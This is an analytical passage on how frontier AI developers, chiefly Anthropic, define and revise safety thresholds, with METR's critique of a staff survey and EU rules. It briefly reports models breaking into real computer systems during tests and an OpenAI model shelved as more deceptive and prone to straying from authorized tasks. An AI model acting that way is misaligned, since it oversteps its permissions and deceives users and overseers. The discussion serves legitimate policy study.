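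Developers can use the two phrases together, as British manufacturers did in their answer to the Law Commissions. Neither phrase sets a level of acceptable risk, so where no public body has set one, the developer chooses the comparison for one phrase and the moral concepts for the other. British manufacturers will have some of this freedom, because the UN regulation also requires them to show that their systems are free from unreasonable risk. But the department has suggested that its statement of safety principles could help interpret that phrase, and a manufacturer will have to persuade a minister who can refuse to authorize the car.

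## How do AI developers define their own thresholds?

Frontier developers write their own thresholds and publish them in documents usually called safety frameworks. A framework starts from a harm the company wants to prevent and a scenario in which an AI model helps cause it. It then names an ability the model would need, a way to test for that ability, and the safeguards the company should have in place once a model has it.

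Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026, when version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect. This version has four thresholds, which cover help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, AI systems that could sabotage the organizations relying on them, and the automation of research.

### From a feared harm to a safeguard

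A model crosses the threshold for known weapons if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a weapon and use it. At each step from harm to safeguard, the company combines what it can measure with what it has to stipulate.

| Step | What Anthropic specifies | What evidence can show | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
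| Harm | Weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | How many people past attacks and outbreaks killed | How much damage is catastrophic |
| Scenario | Attackers with roughly an undergraduate science education | Where such people get stuck | Which attackers to plan for |
| Capability | A model that can "significantly help" them | How much better they do with the model than without it | How much better is significant |
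| Test | Evaluations, without a fixed list | How the model scores | Which score counts as crossing the line |
| Safeguard | A strong argument that small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | How long expert testers take to get around the protections | How long is long enough |

Anthropic defines catastrophic risk in words, as the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, such as threats to human existence. Only its threshold for novel weapons specifies a level of harm, "comparable to or worse than" that of COVID-19, which killed millions of people. That wording dates from May 2026. Three months earlier, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set the threshold at damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19.

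The May revision lowered the amount of harm needed to cross the threshold but raised the level of ability a model must have. A model previously had to give significant help to a moderately resourced team, whereas it now has to replace a specialist of whom there are perhaps a few hundred in the world. A model that merely speeds up a capable team could have crossed the old threshold and might not cross the new one. Anthropic explained that the new wording better matches the threat that concerns the company. That may well be right, but readers can't tell whether the threshold became stricter or looser overall.

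"Significantly" is the most important undefined word. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) partly defined it by comparing what attackers could achieve with the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, assuming they had funding and up to a year. A company can test part of this comparison in an experiment. Suppose 10% of volunteers complete a harmless but similar laboratory task using the internet, and 15% complete it with the model. The gain is five percentage points, and a statistician can calculate how easily chance could have produced it. With 5,000 volunteers in each group, even a gain of 1.5 points would be statistically significant, but that would not show whether the gain was large enough to require new safeguards.

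The fixed date in the comparison is a strength because a rising baseline would hide accumulated risk. Anthropic gave this as its reason, but conceded that the comparison is hard to make in practice. Version 3.4 keeps a 2023 baseline for novel weapons but has no stated baseline for known weapons.

In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic wrote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for these weapons. Instead, it kept a confidential list of worrying abilities, which it planned to share with government AI safety institutes. The secrecy is reasonable, since such a list could help an attacker, but it leaves the public with only the word "significantly". Anthropic's reasoning in the policy was that a threshold was needed because such an ability could greatly increase the number of people able to cause mass harm, and there was no clear reason to expect defenses to improve as fast.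 This is a good argument for having a threshold, but it would support a somewhat higher or lower one equally well.

Anthropic's first policy tried to be more precise about the tests. It called for a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, so that tests would give warning well before a model reached a dangerous level. Anthropic dropped the number. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that by October 2024 its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer, because its techniques could not make such predictions with confidence.

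Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy put the burden of proof on the company. If Anthropic could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. The company had thus decided in advance that it would rather take unneeded precautions than miss a crossed threshold. Version 3.4 has no such presumption. Anthropic now discusses in a risk report, every three to six months, whether it believes it has crossed each threshold.

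The safeguards also depend on which attackers Anthropic chooses to defend against. The security standard in version 2.2 covered theft of a model by criminals, terrorists and corporate spies. Anthropic excluded states that specifically target the company, and about ten other groups with state-level resources, because it judged that the model would not add much to what they could already do. For protections against misuse, it required tests showing that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently. It acknowledged that any principled pass mark would depend on factors such as how quickly it could respond to a breach.

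### What rivals wrote in 2025

The 2025 frameworks of three other developers show how much the companies' choices can differ when they worry about the same weapons.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. A model reached the "High" level in biology if it could give novices with a basic technical background "meaningful" help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI's harm threshold started at thousands of victims, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons starts at the scale of a pandemic that killed millions, but both definitions of ability depend on an adjective. A threshold that specifies the amount of harm is still imprecise unless it also specifies how much the model may increase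 the probability of that harm.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came closer to defining a threshold in terms of risk. A model would reach the first critical capability level for these weapons if it could give actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. This definition allowed for both likelihood and severity, but anyone applying it would still need a figure for "severe" and an estimate of how often such actors would try to cause harm.

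In August 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI published a Risk Management Framework with numerical cut-offs for test scores. The company aimed for its model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about weapons, and to lie less than half the time on a standard test of honesty. Anyone with access to the tests can check these scores, which makes it harder for a company to explain away a bad result. But the scores don't directly measure risk. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The one-in-20 cut-off doesn't account for how persistent attackers are or how useful one answer is to them, and the danger depends on both.

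### Redefining the threshold for automated research

AI companies increasingly use AI to do AI research. If this makes progress much faster, safeguards may not keep up with the dangers. Anthropic's threshold for when this happens has had roughly its present form since March 2025, and the company has had more trouble defining it than any other threshold.

| Version | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
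| 2.2 (May 2025) | Effective compute grows in one year, or is projected to, by as much as in two average years between 2018 and 2024 |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | As before, but with a clarification that this means progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Models could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or the company sees or expects a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation and likely to lead to further acceleration |

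The 2025 definition looks like the most technical of the four, but it depends on an informal estimate. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold per year by multiplying 4.2 for larger training runs, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements made after the main training. Two years at that rate is 35², or 1,225, which the company rounded to 1,000 to set the threshold. The factor of 3 was the informal estimate, and nobody could easily check it. If the company had guessed 2, the threshold would have been about 550, and if it had guessed 4, about 2,200.

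Under the July 2026 revision, version 3.4, AI must double the pace of progress relative to both a world without AI's contribution and the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. Suppose AI progress has been running at ninefold per year and would now slow to threefold because computing power is harder to obtain, but AI systems doing research keep it at ninefold. Threefold growth would take two years to achieve the same progress, so AI has doubled the pace compared with a world without it. This does not cross the threshold, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic argued that in such a case the trend might just be continuing, while the threshold is meant to catch the onset of runaway self-improvement. It added that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

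That reason is coherent, but a company that keeps rewriting a threshold as its models approach it can expect suspicion, and another change invites more. Version 2.2 had a lower threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its newest model had not crossed this threshold, but that it was getting harder to rule out with confidence that it had. Two weeks later, version 3.0 came out without that threshold. The company had already promised reports on the risk of sabotage for its most capable models, and it made sabotage a separate threshold, so some of the protection remained in another form.

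In November 2026, within four months of the July revision, Anthropic determined that it had met the remaining, narrower threshold, based on what it expected from future models, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that the company's July models were already past that threshold. These findings count against the simplest cynical reading, that Anthropic made the July revision only to avoid crossing the threshold.

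Setting the threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress is a choice. Progress at one and a half times the old pace would also strain a company's safeguards, and progress at three times would strain them more. Researchers can estimate the pace, with some difficulty, but the point at which society should insist on stronger protection depends on how much disruption it is prepared to risk.

### From "acceptable levels" to costs and benefits

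Until 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would "keep risks below acceptable levels". It never said what level was acceptable, or to whom. Version 2.2 addresses this in one sentence, where Anthropic says it weighed the risks and benefits of frontier development when it wrote the standards. The thresholds reflected the result, but readers could not see how the company had reached it.

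The company promised that if it could not put the required safeguards or equivalent ones in place, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, the numbers that make it work. It would also pause the training of any model of equal or greater ability until its security was good enough. The company thought such measures would rarely be necessary.

Version 3.0 replaced this arrangement with two lists. One contains measures Anthropic plans to take whatever other companies do. The other is more ambitious, and Anthropic recommends it for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" it alone. The company explained the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which an action that would be best if everyone took it goes badly for anyone who takes it alone. It argued that the total risk from AI depends on all developers. If one paused while the others went ahead with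 weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

This change extended an exception that version 2.2 already had in a footnote. If a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, since its share of the added risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act. Version 3.0 made this reasoning central to the policy, and Anthropic could now loosen its commitments even if no rival had passed a threshold without such safeguards or was about to.

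Anthropic retained some conditional commitments. If it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that every close competitor has strong safeguards, it will match or exceed them, again delaying if necessary. These commitments cover cases in which caution puts the company at the least disadvantage or everyone is already being cautious. The company remains free to decide what to do when it has several close rivals and some are careless, which is the case that matters most for public safety.

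That freedom includes the freedom to stop, as Anthropic clarified in April 2026, and the company has since used it to some extent. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep pace. So the company held models back even though it was no longer bound by a promise. But version 2.2 stated a condition that outsiders could look to for when the kind of pause it described would end, which was that the required security was in place, while a voluntary pause can end whenever the company thinks best.

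Anthropic weakened its promise, but it must now explain in each risk report whether it believes the benefits justify the risks, and if so why. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated the risk from sabotage and from known weapons as "very low but not negligible", from automated research as very low, and from novel weapons as low but with substantial uncertainty. The company concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because continuing kept it in a position to do several potentially beneficial things.

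The new wording makes the value choice more visible. "Acceptable" sounds like a property of the risk that an engineer might measure. "Justified by the benefits" leads readers to ask which benefits, for whom, and who weighed them, and critics can now challenge the company's published answer. The change also brings the company closer to Fischhoff and colleagues' view that people accept options rather than risks.

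The February report does little of this. Of its more than 100 pages, about four cover the benefits of Anthropic's position as a frontier company, and less than one covers the overall judgment. The ratings are in words, so readers can't work out how much worse the risk would have to get before the company reached the opposite conclusion. One of the few figures is for sabotage threats, which become a priority if they would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50% or more. This figure is relative, so it doesn't specify the absolute increase. Even if the benefits outweighed the risks overall, that would not show that the risk is fair to people who are exposed to a pandemic and get little from AI.

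The company therefore explains its choice better than it used to but is less bound by it. Which change matters more depends on whether anyone can act on the explanation. A fixed limit restrains the company even if nobody outside is paying attention, at least until the company rewrites it, whereas a published cost-benefit judgment does so only if someone has both the knowledge to challenge it and the power to make the company respond.

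### When every developer adds only a little

The collective-action argument relies on marginal risk. Other companies have reasoned similarly. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind observed that its measures would protect society only if other developers took similar ones.

How much a safeguard achieves can depend heavily on what rival developers do. Suppose five developers each offer an unprotected model, and criminals with access to one or more of them have a 5% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If one developer pays for strong safeguards, the criminals can use the other four models, so the chance stays at 5%. It falls to zero only if all five developers do the same. In this example, a developer is correct to say that acting alone would lose it customers and prevent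 nothing.

The objection is that all five developers can say the same. Each can correctly show that its own marginal risk is zero, and so meet any marginal limit, yet together they create a 5% chance of catastrophe every year.

The objection also holds if the models are not interchangeable. Suppose each of the five gives a different group of criminals an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. With four models in use, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%, and with the fifth it is about 4.9%. Each developer adds slightly less than one percentage point, so all of them pass a one-point limit. If the public would tolerate no more than 2% from the whole industry, the total is more than twice that, and three of the five developers would have to withdraw to bring it below 2%.

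The first developer to reach a dangerous capability can't use this argument as easily, because no rival has the capability yet. But it can cite rivals that are about to catch up, as the footnote in version 2.2 allowed. The marginal risk then depends on a forecast of what competitors will do, and the company making the forecast benefits if it is pessimistic.

Such a forecast can also leave out the company's own influence on its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, defends the company's strategy partly by arguing that good practices spread. He reports that when job candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, those companies almost always become more interested in it. If so, rivals will probably copy a loosened safeguard too, and the marginal risk of loosening it is larger than it appears in a forecast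 that treats their behavior as fixed.

A developer that counts only its marginal risk should also count only its marginal benefit. If four other models would enable the attack anyway, they would probably also write the software and help with the medical research. Anthropic's February report is fairly consistent about this. It bases its case more on what the company does with its position, such as making safer practices practical and informing the world about AI, than on what any model is good for. These benefits are specific to the company, but they are much harder to measure than sales or cures, and the company is judging the value of its own existence.

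Anthropic has partly answered the objection in its *Risk Report*, which covers both the marginal risk for each threat and an "absolute" risk, the level that would result if every developer had similar models and practices. In the example with interchangeable models, each company would have to report the absolute risk of 5% as well as its marginal risk of zero. This is a good rule that any developer could adopt without waiting for the others, because it only requires openness about the total risk.

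The rule does not specify what a company should do when the total risk is too high. Under version 3.4, if Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must describe how its safeguards compare with those of competitors, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. The decision also needs approval at a higher level than usual. But the policy sets no level of absolute risk at which the company must stop. Amodei considers halting AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. However, he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

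Somebody could keep the five small shares from adding up by setting a limit for the whole industry and dividing it among the developers. With a limit of 2%, each of five developers might be allowed about 0.4 percentage points. Or the companies with the most useful models could get more, or newcomers could get nothing until an older model is retired. Each scheme favors different companies and different members of the public, and no company can impose one on its competitors. Anthropic itself concludes that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate.

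## Who decides when tests cannot show whether a threshold has been crossed?

For now, each developer judges its own safety arguments, and in 2026 some of the tests they rely on could no longer rule out dangerous abilities. A test can do that only while models do badly on it. Once a model solves nearly every task, researchers call the test saturated, because a much better model would score hardly any higher. Anthropic faced this problem in February 2026, when it had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could automate AI research.

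### A survey of sixteen staff

Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for replacing entry-level researchers, but admitted that this verdict required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It set out the evidence later that month in its first *Risk Report*. One set of internal tasks involved improving machine-learning code and training small models, and Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most of them. On another set, made up of research exercises and scaled-down versions of projects that the company's own researchers had worked on, it scored 0.613. Only a score below 0.6 would have ruled out that the model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher, and the test's designer had set that figure by judgment.

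Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. It asked them whether better software around the model was more than 50% likely to turn it into a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none thought so. Staff said the model could not manage an ambiguous week-long task by itself and lacked the organizational knowledge to set priorities. Their estimates of how much it increased their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

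Anthropic argued that if the model couldn't replace an entry-level researcher, it was not close to automating all of the company's AI research. The company used AI research as an early indicator for other fields, such as robotics or cyberwarfare, because it understood AI research best. It concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field was very low.

Five of the 16 people surveyed initially gave an answer other than "unlikely", according to the model's system card, the document Anthropic publishes about a model's tests. Staff running the survey contacted those five. Anthropic reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

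### What METR disputed

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026). It agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the evidence in the company's report.

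The answer options were the survey's worst weakness. The lowest probability staff could choose was "<50%", so someone who thought the chance was 40% gave the same answer as someone who thought it was 1%. If all 16 had thought it was 40%, Anthropic would have reported the same unanimous result, and few people would call a 40% chance very low. The 50% cut-off also contains a value judgment, because under the cost-of-error rule it suits only someone who thinks that missing a crossed threshold is no worse than taking an unneeded precaution. Someone who thinks missing one is nine times as bad would need to know whether the chance was above 10%, which the survey couldn't show.

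METR also doubted that staff could answer accurately. It had found in its own trials with software developers that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work. Anthropic's respondents had an even harder task, because they had to guess what the model could do with tools that nobody had built yet, and some had spent little time with it.

METR also raised two objections to the logic. It was uncertain whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low, because AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing every researcher. For instance, AI could do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyze the results while people chose the direction. METR also thought Anthropic was probably right to treat AI research as an early indicator for other fields, but should have argued for this instead of assuming it.

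METR rated several problems with the survey as minor. The sample of sixteen people was small. The survey's title named the threshold, and the key question appeared under a label about abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months, which might have nudged people toward a reassuring answer. Anthropic also followed up only with the people whose answers were worrying. METR had no reason to think anyone had put strong pressure on them, but it saw only summaries of those conversations.

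METR concluded that the risk was very low mostly because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report. METR had run its own tests on the model, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it was automating a key field of research. But Anthropic could not have relied on those months of use in February, because they resulted from its decision to release the model.

Anthropic answered METR mainly in private correspondence, sharing more monitoring results and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found that this material made a low risk more likely but was still not sufficient. The correspondence also showed that one of the five people contacted had never directly answered the question. Anthropic wrote that this person "was clearly answering something different", but it had counted the missing answer as a no. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance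 below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and published an updated review without that complaint, but recommended that readers use the original. Both versions contain its main objections to the reasoning.

Anthropic and METR had a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic kept a general right to block publication of the review while they were still trying out the process. To its credit, Anthropic allowed a critical review to appear without removing anything. METR wants later agreements to let a company remove sensitive details but not block the whole review.

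### From "very low" to "low"

During 2026, Anthropic changed its ratings of the risk that its models might act on harmful aims of their own, which it calls misalignment or sabotage. In April it published an assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable successor to Opus 4.6. In June it corrected its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 because the ratings in the summary and body did not match. It published its second *Risk Report* on 14 August.

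| Month (2026) | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| February | Mainly Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| June | Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 | "Low" in the summary, then corrected to "very low" |
| August | Models in use by mid-July, including the unreleased "Model 2" | "Low" |

The company noticed that the risk rose between February and April, but the rating stayed "very low", so the category is wide enough to hide that change. In June the company's editors wrote "low" where the assessment's intended rating was "very low".

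Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents for the August increase, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests, after a misconfiguration gave them access to the internet. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", but chose "low" as a precaution because it had become less certain.

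A rating that rises because of uncertainty is hard to interpret. Greater uncertainty should raise a rating of how high the risk could plausibly be, but it need not change a rating of the most likely level of risk. In February, Anthropic stated its uncertainty separately from its rating when it described the risk from novel weapons as low "but with substantial uncertainty". In August it changed the misalignment rating itself because of uncertainty, so a reader who sees only the word "low" can't tell whether the company found more danger or had less confidence in its methods.

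The reasoning behind the August rating has the form of a calculation. Anthropic divided misalignment into kinds, such as a hidden flaw that affects a model's behavior almost everywhere. For each kind, the risk is the probability that it exists, multiplied by the harm it would do and by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. But the company described these quantities in words, not numbers. It called a severe, pervasive hidden flaw "very unlikely" and thought safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such a flaw existed. If one reader takes these phrases to mean 1% and 60%, the chance of an unprevented catastrophe is 0.4% (1% × 40%). If another takes them to mean 5% and 50%, the chance is 2.5% (5% × 50%). Both readers can accept the whole argument and still reach estimates that differ by a factor of about six.

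Mowshowitz found no strict definition separating "very low", "low" and "medium", and would have chosen "medium". He also noticed that Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". If one part of a risk is "low", the overall risk can't be "very low", however low the other parts are.

The August report gives numbers for one danger, a catastrophe from a novel biological weapon. This would require a well-resourced group to try to make such a weapon, succeed, and then use it or let it escape. Mowshowitz reports Anthropic's estimates as 1–10% for an attempt by each group, 1–10% for success, and 5–20% per decade for use. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for a single group. The company's overall range was 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is consistent with about ten such groups.

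The top of that range is 400 times the bottom. In February, Anthropic had cited an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. For a catastrophe of that size, the expected American loss would be about $80 million a year at the bottom of the range and $32 billion a year at the top, although AI would be responsible for only part of it. Anthropic summed up the biological risk as low but not negligible, which gives readers no specific estimate to dispute. Mowshowitz thought even the top figure was too low, but he could say which of the three estimates he disputed and why.

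Ratings can also be wrong because the people choosing them don't know all the relevant facts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes one such case, in which the filters were missing for eleven months. No test of a model's abilities would have caught this. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also retroactively raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low" in the August chapter on weapons.

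Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low but wrote that it was less confident than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. In a new test, models have to find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8%, up from 54.8% for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic thought that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. The new test can register improvements again, but the 85% mark is a judgment, as the earlier 0.6 mark was.

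### Weighing the benefits

In February, Anthropic concluded that each risk was low and then, "with this in mind", that its work passed a cost-benefit test. The second conclusion therefore depended on the risks being rated low. In August, the misalignment rating rose one step, and the company again concluded that continuing was justified.

According to Mowshowitz's summary of the August reasons, Anthropic pointed to its delayed and restricted release of Mythos Preview, its refusal to allow certain uses in surveillance and autonomous weapons, its support for some safety laws, and its openness about risks. But it also acknowledged that it speeds up AI development elsewhere, because rivals train on its models' outputs and use Claude in their own research, its ideas spread, and its success attracts investment to the field.

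Both lists are sensible, but Anthropic did not say how much acceleration one good law or one cautious release makes up for, so a reader could agree with every item and still reach the opposite conclusion. Mowshowitz thinks the benefits are real, that the answer depends heavily on how the company behaves in future, and that the company obviously can't be objective about it.

### Who signs off

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy assigns these judgments to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Internal specialists draft each *Risk Report* and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or release. They inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors and whose members have no financial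 stake in the company. The policy adds further checks in certain cases.

| Case | Who must approve the report | Must an outsider review it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No |
| Marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead | The same two, plus the board and the trust | Not for that reason |
| The report covers a model past the automated-research threshold, and the public version leaves out important information | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes |
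| The trust asks for a review | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, though it may stay private |

Most of the extra checks depend on the same conclusions they are meant to check. An outside review is compulsory only if the trust asks for one, or if the company both concludes that a model crossed the automated-research threshold and leaves important information out of the public report. If the company wrongly concludes that the model did not cross the threshold, only a request from the trust can force a review. Under these rules, Anthropic would have needed an outside review for Opus 4.6 only if the trust had asked, so METR's review of the first report went beyond what the current policy automatically requires. Similarly, a company that rates a risk as low has little need to argue that its own share of the risk is small, and without that argument the decision stays with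 the two executives. The policy does not define "low" or "high", even though the choice between them can determine who makes the decision.

The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy and, with the chief executive, proposes changes to it, which take effect only if the board approves them after consulting the trust. So one officer can help write a threshold, interpret it and decide whether a model has crossed it. A small company might reasonably combine these jobs, because few people understand both the models and the policy. But if the officer misjudges the danger, the error can affect all three.

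Anthropic has some safeguards against this. At least 200 employees see the full report, staff can report breaches anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. The trust must approve outside reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in the company. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, though not whether its conclusions were right. In April 2026 the trust gained the power to request a review, but it did not use that power for the August report. Mowshowitz thought it should next time.

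### The model OpenAI held back

In August, OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, Axios reported. This put the burden of proof on showing that the model was safe. In February, by contrast, Anthropic had relied on a survey after a test could no longer rule out the ability it was checking for.

The following month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorized.

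Jain's statement describes the kind of failure but not the threshold. Every current model deceives users occasionally, so a company that wants to release anything has to decide how often is too often, and in which situations. The statement shows that OpenAI had a threshold and was willing to give up a planned release rather than cross it. Outsiders would need to know what the threshold was to judge whether it was strict enough.

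OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and said that month that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The new model may have behaved better, the company may have added safeguards around it, or it may have judged the same behavior differently. Distinguishing these explanations would require both models' results on the same tests and the pass mark for each. A company deserves some credit for stopping, because it gives something up by doing so, but it should explain a decision to start again at least as fully as the decision to stop.

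### Judgment without false precision

Anthropic defends its approach by first pointing out that somebody has to use judgment. It says in its policy that it can't yet specify which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. On automated research, it wrote in February that it had no consensus on a specific likelihood. If it had published a figure anyway, readers might have mistaken it for a measurement. They might have made the same mistake with the 2025 threshold that depended on an informal factor of three.

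Others have supported parts of this defense. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), from a research group that studies AI governance, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow, although it notes that the new reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Mowshowitz was skeptical of the reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed failures that it could have kept quiet. In an earlier review, *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), he wrote that the company was right to release that model but that its system for deciding "has broken down". He expects both Anthropic and OpenAI to ignore or rewrite a threshold if a harmless model technically crosses it, and to act on a danger even if their thresholds miss it.

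If he is right, the companies' good sense protects the public more than their thresholds do. He is uneasy about this and wants companies to honor a threshold even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons not to count it.

The defense is convincing as a case for relying on judgment, but much less so as a case for avoiding numbers. A company can publish a range and label it as opinion, so it doesn't have to choose between a vague word and a single false figure. METR suggested that Anthropic let staff write down any percentage, or at least offer them the option "<1%". Suppose 11 of the 16 had written 5% and the other five 60%. The average would have been about 22%, and readers would have seen that the staff disagreed. Those figures would be no more objective than the answers Anthropic collected, but people could compare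 them with what happened later and learn whose judgment to trust. Anthropic's biological estimates show that it can publish such figures.

Publishing the judgment was useful. METR could find the miscounted answer and the loaded wording only because Anthropic described the survey and shared its questions. But METR's review appeared about three months after the release, too late to change the decision, though it could still correct the argument. Under the current policy, outside reviewers receive a report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. It plans to work toward having reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may later require this, but even then the two executives would already have approved the report.

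## How much of the choice do AI laws leave to companies?

Developers used to make all of these judgments themselves. Laws in the EU, California and New York now settle some of them and leave the rest to developers. The laws differ in who defines the harm, who sets the acceptable level of risk, who judges whether a developer has met it, and who can overrule that judgment.

### Europe asks developers to justify their own criteria

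The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced AI models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it doesn't say how far they must reduce them. These risks include "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if they stem from the abilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely. The requirement has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaches a year later.

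In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice that explains how companies can comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The Safety and Security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each one, the company must "describe and justify" how it will decide whether the risk is acceptable. It normally does this by defining tiers of risk based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company also has to allow a safety margin, and may go ahead only if the risks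 "are determined to be acceptable". The company makes that determination itself, using criteria it wrote.

So one signatory could set its highest tier for biological weapons at models that significantly help a science graduate, while another could set it at models that replace a rare specialist. Both could comply if they justified their choices. A signatory must also always have a tier its model hasn't reached, so if the model reaches the top tier, the signatory has to define a higher one.

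The Commission's AI Office can overrule the company. It receives the company's framework and its report on each model, and it can demand more information or test the model itself. The Commission can then order further safeguards or have the model withdrawn from the European market. Officials will find these strong powers easier to use against a company that reasons badly than against one that reasons well but tolerates a high risk. They can cite the code if a company ignores its own test results or leaves no safety margin. But to reject a careful argument for accepting a risk they think is too high, they need their own view of what is acceptable, and neither the Act nor the code provides one.

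### The role of standards bodies

The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of medical devices. Under these rules, the risk that remains after the provider has taken precautions must be "judged to be acceptable". The provider usually makes that judgment first, and technical standards are supposed to explain how to make it.

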